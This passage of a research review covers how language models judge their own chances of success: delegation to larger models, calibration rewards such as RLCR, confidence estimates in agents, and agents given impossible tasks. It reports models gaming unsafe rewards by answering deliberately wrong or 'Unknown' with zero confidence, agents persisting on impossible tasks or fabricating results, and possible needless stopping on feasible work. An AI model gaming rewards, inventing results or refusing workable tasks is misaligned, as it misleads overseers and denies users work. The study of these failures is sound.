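The researchers also measured how much these decisions help someone who pays for calls to a stronger model. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the mathematics problems correctly, and Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 86%. When the trained Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 problems to the larger model, the pair got 80% right. Delegating 73 problems at random would have given 72%. When the trained Qwen3-1.7B delegated 96 problems, the pair got 73% right, compared with 65% for random delegation.

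A problem that the small model can't solve may also be too hard for the large one. In an experiment on science problems, Qwen3-1.7B failed in 49.1% of cases. This total includes 29.9 percentage points where Qwen3-32B could have solved the problem and 19.2 points where both models failed, so calling the larger model would have been wasted.

For this situation, the researchers changed the reward. Choosing to solve earned the small model's success rate on the problem, p_S, and delegating earned the large model's success rate, p_L, minus a price λ for the call. Delegating therefore pays if

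p_L − p_S > λ.

Suppose delegating deducts 0.3 from the reward. If the small model succeeds 20% of the time and the large one 80%, the expected reward is 0.5 for delegating and 0.2 for solving. If the rates are 0% and 20%, the expected reward for delegating is −0.1, so the small model should keep the problem even though it will certainly fail. The trained models chose better than the other practical methods tested at the same number of calls. But when the deduction was large, they stopped delegating altogether, partly because GRPO again had only identical decisions to compare.

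### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model's decisions to delegate may reflect its own abilities, or only how hard the problems are for models in general. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested this on the Python problems by comparing each Qwen model with OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model from another laboratory. They measured both models' success rates from 32 attempts per problem.

The Qwen models' decisions to solve or delegate followed their own success rates more closely than OLMoE's success rate. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the correlation between a Qwen model's decisions and its own success rate was 0.22 to 0.32. The correlation between its decisions and OLMoE's success rate was 0.04 to 0.09 when its own success rate was held constant. Delegating the same number of problems, but choosing those OLMoE solved least often, gave a macro F1 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the Qwen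 models' own decisions.

These results show that the models learned more than what is hard for OLMoE. But a model closer to Qwen in strength and training might predict Qwen's successes much better than OLMoE does. The researchers also used OLMoE's results as a measure of difficulty and did not train it to predict what Qwen could solve.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, from a question alone, whether each of the two models would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

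| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicting model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. The prediction accuracies are weak support for this, because Qwen answers about 83.5% of MMLU correctly and Llama about 78.3%, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. By AUROC, which is more informative, Qwen predicted its own correctness three points better than Llama predicted Qwen's, but Qwen also predicted Llama's correctness slightly better than Llama did.

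Among smaller models, the stronger model usually predicted success more accurately, regardless of whose answers it judged. Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen2.5-7B's success with an AUROC of 0.751, while Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own with 0.719. Another experiment with the same self-prediction setup gave 0.730, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

When judging whether a model's answers are correct, having records of other models' successes and failures can help more than being that model. After training on the records of eight models, including its own, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own record alone. The larger dataset had about eight times as many examples, which may account for some of the gain. The model trained on all eight records also ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a model trained on trivia, with an AUROC of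 0.896 compared with 0.895. Its probabilities were less well calibrated on trivia, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023, until they were corrected using 5% of the trivia data.

However, comparisons over all questions may hide self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models either both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model can therefore predict another model's success mostly by predicting its own.

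Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations taken after the question from either that model or another. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions of this kind, each model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, about 1.5 to 3.5 points of AUROC on TriviaQA when the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B to the comparison. On mathematics, there was no advantage even where the models disagreed.

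This test is somewhat unfair to the outside model. If its activations partly reflect whether it will succeed itself, they favor the wrong prediction about the other model on the selected questions. But that could happen only if activations contain information about a particular model's success, so the result is still evidence for some self-knowledge about facts. It also agrees with the small gaps that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia questions that only one of two models could answer.

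Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorized, while success in mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, RLVR gave its highest scores in mathematics. Those scores may therefore come largely from better judgement of which problems are hard for models of about the same strength. The coding results suggest knowledge more specific to the model, but only by comparison with OLMoE. A stronger test would use RLVR to train a different model of equal ability on Qwen3-4B's labels, then compare how accurately the two models identify the problems Qwen3-4B can solve.

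## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

The reward for solving or delegating teaches a model a single threshold for attempting a task. A stated probability is more flexible, because users who lose different amounts from a failed attempt can each apply their own threshold. But the probability has to be accurate, and rewarding correct answers doesn't make it accurate.

### Correct answers, overconfident probabilities

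*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with RLVR on three Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice commonsense questions or decided whether a user's prompt was safe. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability of the token that gave its final decision, rather than asking it for a number. The table gives the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

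| Version | Commonsense: accuracy | Commonsense: ECE | Safety: accuracy | Safety: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 0.299 | 82.2% | 0.162 |
| SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 83.7% | 0.035 |
| RLVR | 73.7% | 0.244 | 87.8% | 0.122 |

RLVR improved accuracy most but left the model extremely overconfident. The model's ECE fell almost entirely because its accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. On the commonsense questions, that sum was 97% before RLVR and 98% after.

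The cause seems to be that these models reason before they decide. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the original models, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them, whether or not the decision was right. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision, the model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, and GRPO has almost no cautious responses to reinforce.

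The SFT versions answered without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. SFT also applied log loss, a proper scoring rule, to the same token used to measure confidence. Ordinary RLVR rewards a correct decision equally whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

This is compatible with the good results of RLVR in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. There, the reward depended on the model's judgement of whether it could solve the problem, so better judgement earned more reward. The model may still have given each "solve" or "delegate" decision a probability close to 1.

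Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss on the decision token to reduce the overconfidence. It pushes the probability of the chosen option towards 1 when the decision is correct and towards an even split between the options when it is wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced ECE on the commonsense questions from 0.244 to 0.160 without lowering accuracy. But the loss still favours some overconfidence. If a model is right in 80% of similar two-way decisions, the loss is lowest when the model gives its choice a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

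### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A developer can also have the model state a number and reward its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer and states a confidence q. Its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a confidence of 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

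The Brier term makes the true probability the best one to state. The model might still do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, because that forecast is perfect. But if an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model states p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward always rises with p, the chance that the answer is correct, so the model earns the most by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer earns zero reward.

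The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model's chance of success would vary between questions. They trained a separate version on mathematics. The table gives the change from ordinary RLVR to RLCR.

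| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.25 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration, so it did more than lower every estimate. However, discrimination improved only moderately. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while stating 62.1% for every question would give 0.235.

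Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Telling the RLVR model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the discussion. A second model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and better in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR did better than this separate judge on unfamiliar subjects, and it needs only one model.

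Later tests by other groups confirmed the lower calibration error but found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics. Compared with RLVR, RLCR cut ECE from 0.40 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.16 for Qwen3-8B, while accuracy fell by 2.0 and 0.6 percentage points. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ECE fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 and accuracy fell by more than seven points, though AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

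Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight of the Brier term and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Their RLCR model also stayed very overconfident on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions outside its training data. Its accuracy of 38% and ECE of 0.56 imply an average stated confidence of about 94%. The proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration describes the best possible model, so it doesn't guarantee that a limited training run will improve both, or that the confidence estimates will stay accurate in another subject.

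### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't simply replace the Brier term. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the log score, an honest model with a chance p of being correct expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the 0 a model gets for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. A larger bonus for correct answers would lower the break-even point but never remove it. The slope of the log terms falls without limit as p approaches zero, so for any fixed bonus, there are questions hard enough that trying to answer correctly has a lower expected reward than deliberately answering wrongly.

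The Brier term causes the same problem if it has too much weight. With twice the weight, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any p below 0.5.

| Chance of a correct answer | Brier term, weight 1 | Brier term, weight 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated chance 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

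Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of zero. With the Brier term, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero while its ECE and Brier score were perfect. On HotpotQA, however, the log version had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. But when the researchers took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it only for calibration, its accuracy on HotpotQA also fell to zero.

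In a study of reward functions from July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this gaming. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Deliberate failure never pays if

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

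The equation makes the true probability the best one to state. The inequality requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. RLCR meets both conditions, since both fractions are −2 and f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the Brier term gives f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0, which violates the inequality.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Removing relevant paragraphs makes a question harder.

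| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier term, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. In some responses, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This is false abstention wherever the model could have answered correctly, though a developer who looked only at calibration might mistake it for honest caution. The reward favors abstaining on every question that the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly.

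The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to fail deliberately. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero with either unsafe reward. On BigMath, another set, the double Brier term had almost no effect, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference. A log score with a weight of about 0.19 caused no visible gaming on any of the datasets, probably because at that weight deliberate failure raises the expected reward only on questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly.

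Even safe rewards can leave models with different biases. One of the researchers' rewards gives c, the model's stated confidence, for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Under the Brier term, either error lowers it by 0.04. Rewards that punish overestimates more heavily generally left models less overconfident, even though stating the true chance maximizes the expected value of every proper reward. A developer can therefore use the choice of reward to make a partly trained model more optimistic or more cautious.

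### Scoring every step against the final outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) extended the method to agents that take many actions and so have no single answer to rate. After choosing each action, the agent states a confidence from 0 to 100 that the whole attempt will succeed. Every estimate gets the label 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. This avoids having to decide whether an individual action was correct, which is often unclear when several routes lead to the goal.

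The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. Hathidara first trained it offline, on recorded attempts by the untrained agent. The reward gave a weight of 0.5 to repeating the recorded action, 0.3 to a Brier term and 0.2 to writing the confidence in the right format.

Hathidara tested the estimates on further recordings and compared the agent with a simple formula based only on the step number and the length of the output. Attempts that have already run long tend to fail, so an agent could seem to judge its chances well merely by lowering its confidence over time. The last column is for the trained agent's estimate after removing the part that these two quantities explain.

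| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC, step number and length only | AUROC, trained, with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The agent learned something beyond how long it had been working, but in ALFWorld and TextWorld the simple formula was still the better predictor. The untrained model's token probabilities also contained much of this information. Their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty based on how evenly probability is spread over possible tokens, gave AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806. In ALFWorld, entropy was a better predictor than the trained agent's stated confidence.

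After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step in each environment to be part of a successful attempt. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps.

### Six rewards that rank steps about equally well

Hathidara also compared six forms of the confidence reward on WebShop.

| Confidence reward | What it rewards | AUROC |
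|---|---|---|
| Spherical | True probability (proper) | 0.882 |
| Brier | True probability (proper) | 0.864 |
| Ranking | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.845 |
| Absolute error | 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer the truth | 0.839 |
| Logarithmic | True probability (proper) | 0.828 |
| Decision | Confidence on the correct side of 50% | 0.820 |
| None (task reward only) | – | 0.559 |

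The differences among the six forms are similar in size to those between repeated runs, so they don't establish that any form is better. Having some reward for confidence evidently matters more than its exact form, though the measured advantage over the task reward alone is probably inflated. Without a confidence reward, the model gave a readable estimate only 56% of the time, and Hathidara counted each missing estimate as 50%, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

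AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't measure whether any of the rewards makes the agent overconfident. The study doesn't report calibration error for each reward, but its appendices contain some evidence about the ranking reward. On a separate set of WebShop recordings, this reward lowered ECE from 0.452 to 0.185. In another test, stated confidence averaged 86% among steps rated at least 80%, but only 33% of those steps belonged to successful attempts. Among steps rated between 20% and 80%, it averaged 61%, and 20% belonged to successful attempts. The agent ranked the two groups correctly but was still overconfident, by 53 percentage points in the first and 41 in the second.

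A ranking reward does not penalize such an error. Even a proper reward would have led to optimistic estimates on the WebShop training data, because Hathidara balanced the data by raising the share of steps from successful attempts from 7.2% to 35%. A model that learned the balanced data perfectly would give an average step a 35% chance of success instead of 7%. Saerens and colleagues' correction for a changed mix of examples would fix this without changing the ranking.

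The choice of training algorithm made more difference than the form of the reward. With the ranking reward and a term that favours middling estimates, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs. A variant that compares each response with the average of the others reached 0.801 and 0.876.

### Training on the agent's own attempts

In the online experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld. Each round of training used four tasks with six attempts at each, and the reward combined success at the task with the accuracy of the stated confidence. Hathidara tested four versions on 128 new tasks, along with a control that was rewarded for the task and the format but not for accurate confidence.

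All four versions added a small term to keep the estimates from collapsing onto a single value. The spread term rewards estimates near 50%, while the dispersion term rewards estimates far from the group's average. Two versions also balanced successes and failures, so both counted equally within a group of attempts.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC, first three steps |
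|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.419 | 0.689 |
| Control | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.429 | 0.708 |
| Brier, spread | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.115 | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier, spread | 19.7% | 16.3% | 0.114 | 0.765 |
| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.054 | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 20.3% | 8.2% | 0.053 | 0.737 |

Training lowered the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12, with almost no change in its success at the tasks. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence estimates overall. Failed attempts take more steps than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps came from successful attempts, while the untrained agent's confidence averaged 47.5%. An agent that stated 5% every time would get about the same Brier score as the trained versions, which scored 0.044 to 0.054.

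The first three steps are a better test of judgement because the step number alone doesn't help predict success there. On these steps, AUROC rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the control. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%. The agents therefore became somewhat better judges, but the large improvement in calibration came mostly from correcting their general optimism.

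The evidence comes from a small model from 2024, with one training run per version. The AUROC of a version with 14 billion parameters rose only from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be chance. In online training on WebShop, the agent completed under 2% of tasks, too few to judge how accurate its estimates were.

### Side effects of spread and balance

The spread term distorts the estimate that the Brier term is meant to make accurate. Its value is 4c(1 − c), which is highest at a confidence of 50%. With weight w, the agent gets the best expected reward by maximizing

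−(c − p)² + 4wc(1 − c),

where p is the true chance of success. Setting the slope to zero gives

c = (p + 2w) / (1 + 4w).

With Hathidara's weight of 0.10, an agent with a 90% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 79% (1.1/1.4). With a 5% chance, it does so by stating 18%. The term therefore makes the agent understate its chances on easy tasks and overstate them on hard ones. It preserves the order of the estimates, and a developer can reverse the shift by calculating 1.4c − 0.2, where c is the stated confidence.

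The ALFWorld results partly fit this formula. About 5% of all steps came from successful attempts, for which the formula predicts an average confidence of 18%, and the two versions with the spread term averaged 16%. In the first three steps, about 20% came from successful attempts, for which the formula predicts 29%, but the agents averaged only 18% to 19%, so they hadn't learned to follow the reward exactly.

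The spread term may also harm the ranking. In the offline WebShop experiments with the ranking reward, AUROC fell from 0.746 without the term to 0.556 at its highest weight. In a test on other recordings, however, AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.795 at a weight of 0.10.

Balancing successes and failures causes another distortion. Suppose the agent succeeds in one of six attempts at a task and states the same confidence c each time, because it can't tell the attempts apart. The ordinary Brier term is best at c = 1/6. Balancing gives the one success as much total weight as the five failures, so the average penalty becomes

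½(1 − c)² + ½c²,

which is lowest at 50%. It would also be lowest at 50% with five successes and one failure. If all six attempts fail, there is nothing to balance, and the best statement is zero. A task with a true success rate of one in six produces six failures about a third of the time. Over many such groups, the best shared estimate is therefore about 40%, still far above the true 17%.

The average confidence in ALFWorld doesn't show this pull. It was about the same with and without balancing. Longer failed attempts may have cancelled the pull. For example, if a success takes 8 steps, a failure takes 30 and every step counts equally, failures still carry most of the weight after balancing, and the best single estimate for all steps is 8/38, or 21%.

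Balancing could also reward failure. If the weights multiply the whole Brier reward, 1 − (c − y)², one failure in a group of six attempts has a weight of 3 and each success has a weight of 0.6. With a confidence of 50% throughout, the failure earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, while each success earns 0.6 × 0.75 + 1 = 1.45, where the 1 is for completing the task. GRPO would then make the failed attempt's actions more likely. The agents' success rates didn't fall, perhaps because this agent failed most of its attempts and the weights favour success in groups with few successes.

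### Which tasks will fail, and which attempts

An agent can rank its steps well because it recognizes hard tasks or because it notices that the current attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated these abilities with different versions of AUROC. The between-task version gives every step of a task the same score, the agent's average confidence on that task. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so recognizing hard tasks can't raise the score. A stricter within-task version compares only steps at the same position in their attempts, which removes the effect of how far along the agent is.

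| AUROC | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| All tasks together, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |

Hathidara chose the within-task measure in advance as the main test, and none of the versions passed it. Among tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, within-task AUROC fell slightly for all four versions, but each version had only 7 to 13 such tasks, so these changes could be due to chance. The stricter comparison at equal step numbers found no significant change either.

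Training helped the agent recognize hard tasks sooner. When the untrained agent gave its most likely output, it stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks, and its estimates began to differ only after the environment had responded to its first action. The trained agents gave different estimates at the first step. For judging whole tasks, however, these estimates were little more informative than the untrained agent's estimates a few steps later. Among the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

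GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which helps explain why an agent learns to predict which tasks it will complete more easily than which attempts will succeed. If all six attempts at a task fail, an attempt with a stated confidence of 40% gets a Brier reward of 0.84 and one with 60% gets 0.64. The update therefore lowers the agent's confidence on that task at every step, including the first. If three attempts succeed and three fail, the successes raise the estimate and the failures lower it, and these effects largely cancel out unless the agent can see a difference between the attempts. At the first step, it has seen the same description each time. If success depends on actions it has yet to choose, it can't fully predict the outcome, however good its judgement.

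In TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. But the control without a confidence reward had about the same early within-task AUROC, so Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to that reward.

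## Agents given tasks that cannot be completed

Hathidara's agents learned to recognize hard tasks, but those tasks all had a solution. An agent may also get an impossible task, such as paying a bill without access to a payment system. A chatbot that attempts such a task produces a useless answer, while an agent may keep spending money, changing files or looking for another way to reach the goal. *Agentic Self-Awareness* reports that OpenAI investigated a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that persistence on apparently impossible tasks was one of the patterns that contributed to it.

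### Removing a tool that the task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made ordinary agent tasks impossible by taking away tools. Their procedure, FeasiGen, has three steps:

1. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing collections. Each task comes with a fixed list of tools, so an agent can't look for others.
2. If all three models complete a task, a program finds the tools that every one of them used.
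3. The program removes those tools from the list.

Suppose the task is to book a flight. One model uses the search, booking and payment tools, another uses the calendar, booking and payment tools, and the third uses only booking and payment. The program removes the booking and payment tools because all three models used them.

This produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 originals. People checked 283 of them and judged 268 (94.7%) impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job. For example, the program had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine.

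The researchers told every model to check first whether the available tools were sufficient. If they weren't, the model had to reply with "STOP" and name what was missing. The researchers did not allow it to answer from its own knowledge or improvise with unrelated tools. The experiment therefore measures how well models carry out an explicit instruction to check, and they might stop less often without that instruction.

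The table gives averages over the four collections. The rate of wrongly continuing is the share of impossible tasks on which a model doesn't stop, or 100% minus infeasible recall.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Impossible tasks wrongly continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
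| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Stopping early saves computation. Runs that stopped used 1,300 to 3,800 tokens on average, depending on the model, while runs that wrongly continued used 3,900 to 10,300. Part of this gap may arise because models stop more readily on short tasks.

Some of the replies counted as wrong continuations may have been honest. Cheng and colleagues counted a reply as stopping only if it contained "STOP" or an equivalent statement. When Qwen3.5-397B reasoned before replying, it sometimes suggested outside services, which a user might find more helpful than a bare refusal. It wrongly continued on 44.7% of the tasks with reasoning and 40.0% without. For the 35B and 122B versions, however, reasoning lowered the rate by almost 15 points.

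### Stopping and success on the original tasks

A model's skill at the original tasks is a poor predictor of whether it will stop on impossible ones. The DeepSeek and Qwen models all completed between 56% and 60% of the original tasks, but they wrongly continued on 45% to 74% of the impossible ones, depending on the model.

The two OpenAI models stopped most often and also completed the fewest original tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 is better at distinguishing feasible tasks from impossible ones. But it might also stop too readily on feasible tasks, which would lower its success rate. The study doesn't report how often models stopped on feasible tasks.

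The individual collections support both explanations. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each completed 19.4% of the original tasks, but GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 35.5% of the impossible ones, compared with 97.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. On StableToolBench, which is built on real-world web services, GPT-5.5 again wrongly continued less often than Qwen3.5-9B (13.0% compared with 68.7%), but it also completed fewer of the original tasks (55.9% compared with 69.3%).

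The size of the benchmark is another hint of false abstention. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 and the other two models had completed, and API-Bank's 209 tasks yielded 184 impossible versions. In the evaluation, GPT-5.5 completed only 45.9% of the 209 originals, or about 96. Unless several impossible versions came from the same original, it failed at least 88 tasks that it had completed before. Needless stopping under the new prompt could explain this, but so could differences in scoring.

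### A planner and an executor

The paper also tests splitting the work between two models, a planner that breaks the task down and identifies the abilities it requires, and an executor that then calls the tools. It reports that this reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. These figures match the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and with GPT-5.5 as its planner, rather than an average over models. GPT-5.5 alone wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases, so much of the improvement could come from having a model that stops more often decide whether to continue.

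Comparing each planner with the same model working alone avoids this problem:

| Model | Wrongly continued alone | Wrongly continued as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

All four models wrongly continued with impossible tasks less often as planners than when working alone, and the two that had stopped least often when working alone improved most. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a planner has to list the necessary abilities before any agent calls a tool, which makes a missing tool easier to notice. If so, the models could already recognize many impossible tasks but didn't do so while trying to carry them out.

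Planners may also reject more tasks in general, whether or not they are possible. The researchers couldn't detect this because they ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. To calculate a combined score for both kinds of task, they assumed that each pair would complete as many original tasks as its executor had completed alone.

On that assumption, GPT-5.5's combined score rises from 61.2% to 67.9% when Qwen3.5-122B plans for it. The gain would disappear if the planner also stopped about a fifth of the feasible tasks that GPT-5.5 would otherwise have completed. Testing the planner on the original tasks would show whether it does.

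### Correct answers without the tool

Cheng and colleagues report that models often gave correct answers to the impossible tasks, from 223 times for GPT-5.5 to 678 times for Qwen3.5-9B. They checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that models had memorized answers from the public collections. If so, ordinary scores on those collections overstate what agents can do.

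The reported number of correct answers is doubtful because, for every model and collection, it equals the number of tasks wrongly continued. This would mean that models never answered incorrectly when they continued, but the researchers elsewhere describe the same runs as ending in failure.

A model that answers correctly without the tool has not necessarily memorized the benchmark. It may, for example, know a word's definition without a dictionary tool. The prompt forbade using that knowledge, so the model was required to stop. But a user who only wants the definition would consider the task feasible, so the label "impossible" depends partly on the rules of the experiment.

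### Noticing an obstacle and stopping

An agent can notice that a task is impossible and carry on, like the reasoning models that recognized flawed questions and answered them anyway. *Agentic Self-Awareness*, from researchers at Salesforce, measures this behavior in GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on simulated customer service for a shop. The researchers altered feasible tasks to create blocked ones and kept the originals as controls. Some blocked tasks lack something necessary, some have conflicting or unclear requirements, and some contain an obstacle that appears only during the work, such as an order that turns out to belong to another customer.

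One command-line task asks the agent to recover eleven records, but only five ever existed. To meet the full standard for stopping, the agent must:

- identify the obstacle, which here is that six of the records don't exist;
- not fabricate a result, for instance by inventing six records;
- formally abandon the task, which in the command-line tasks means writing a file called infeasible.md;
- give the correct reason, so a file that blames a damaged disk doesn't count;
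- take this action itself, without the surrounding software doing it.

The last requirement matters because software can produce what looks like a good decision by the agent. In one test, the software around the agent wrote 53 valid files for 64 blocked tasks. This would have counted as an 83% success rate, although the agent had written none of the files.

When given instructions on how to abandon a task, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84.4%) but met the full standard in only 26 (40.6%). In at least 28 tasks, then, it identified the obstacle but failed the standard. It didn't necessarily ignore the obstacle in all 28, because an agent that recovered the five real records and told the user that the others never existed would also fail if it didn't write the required file. These failures therefore include procedural ones, which matter less than inventing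 records.

### Selecting the software around the agent

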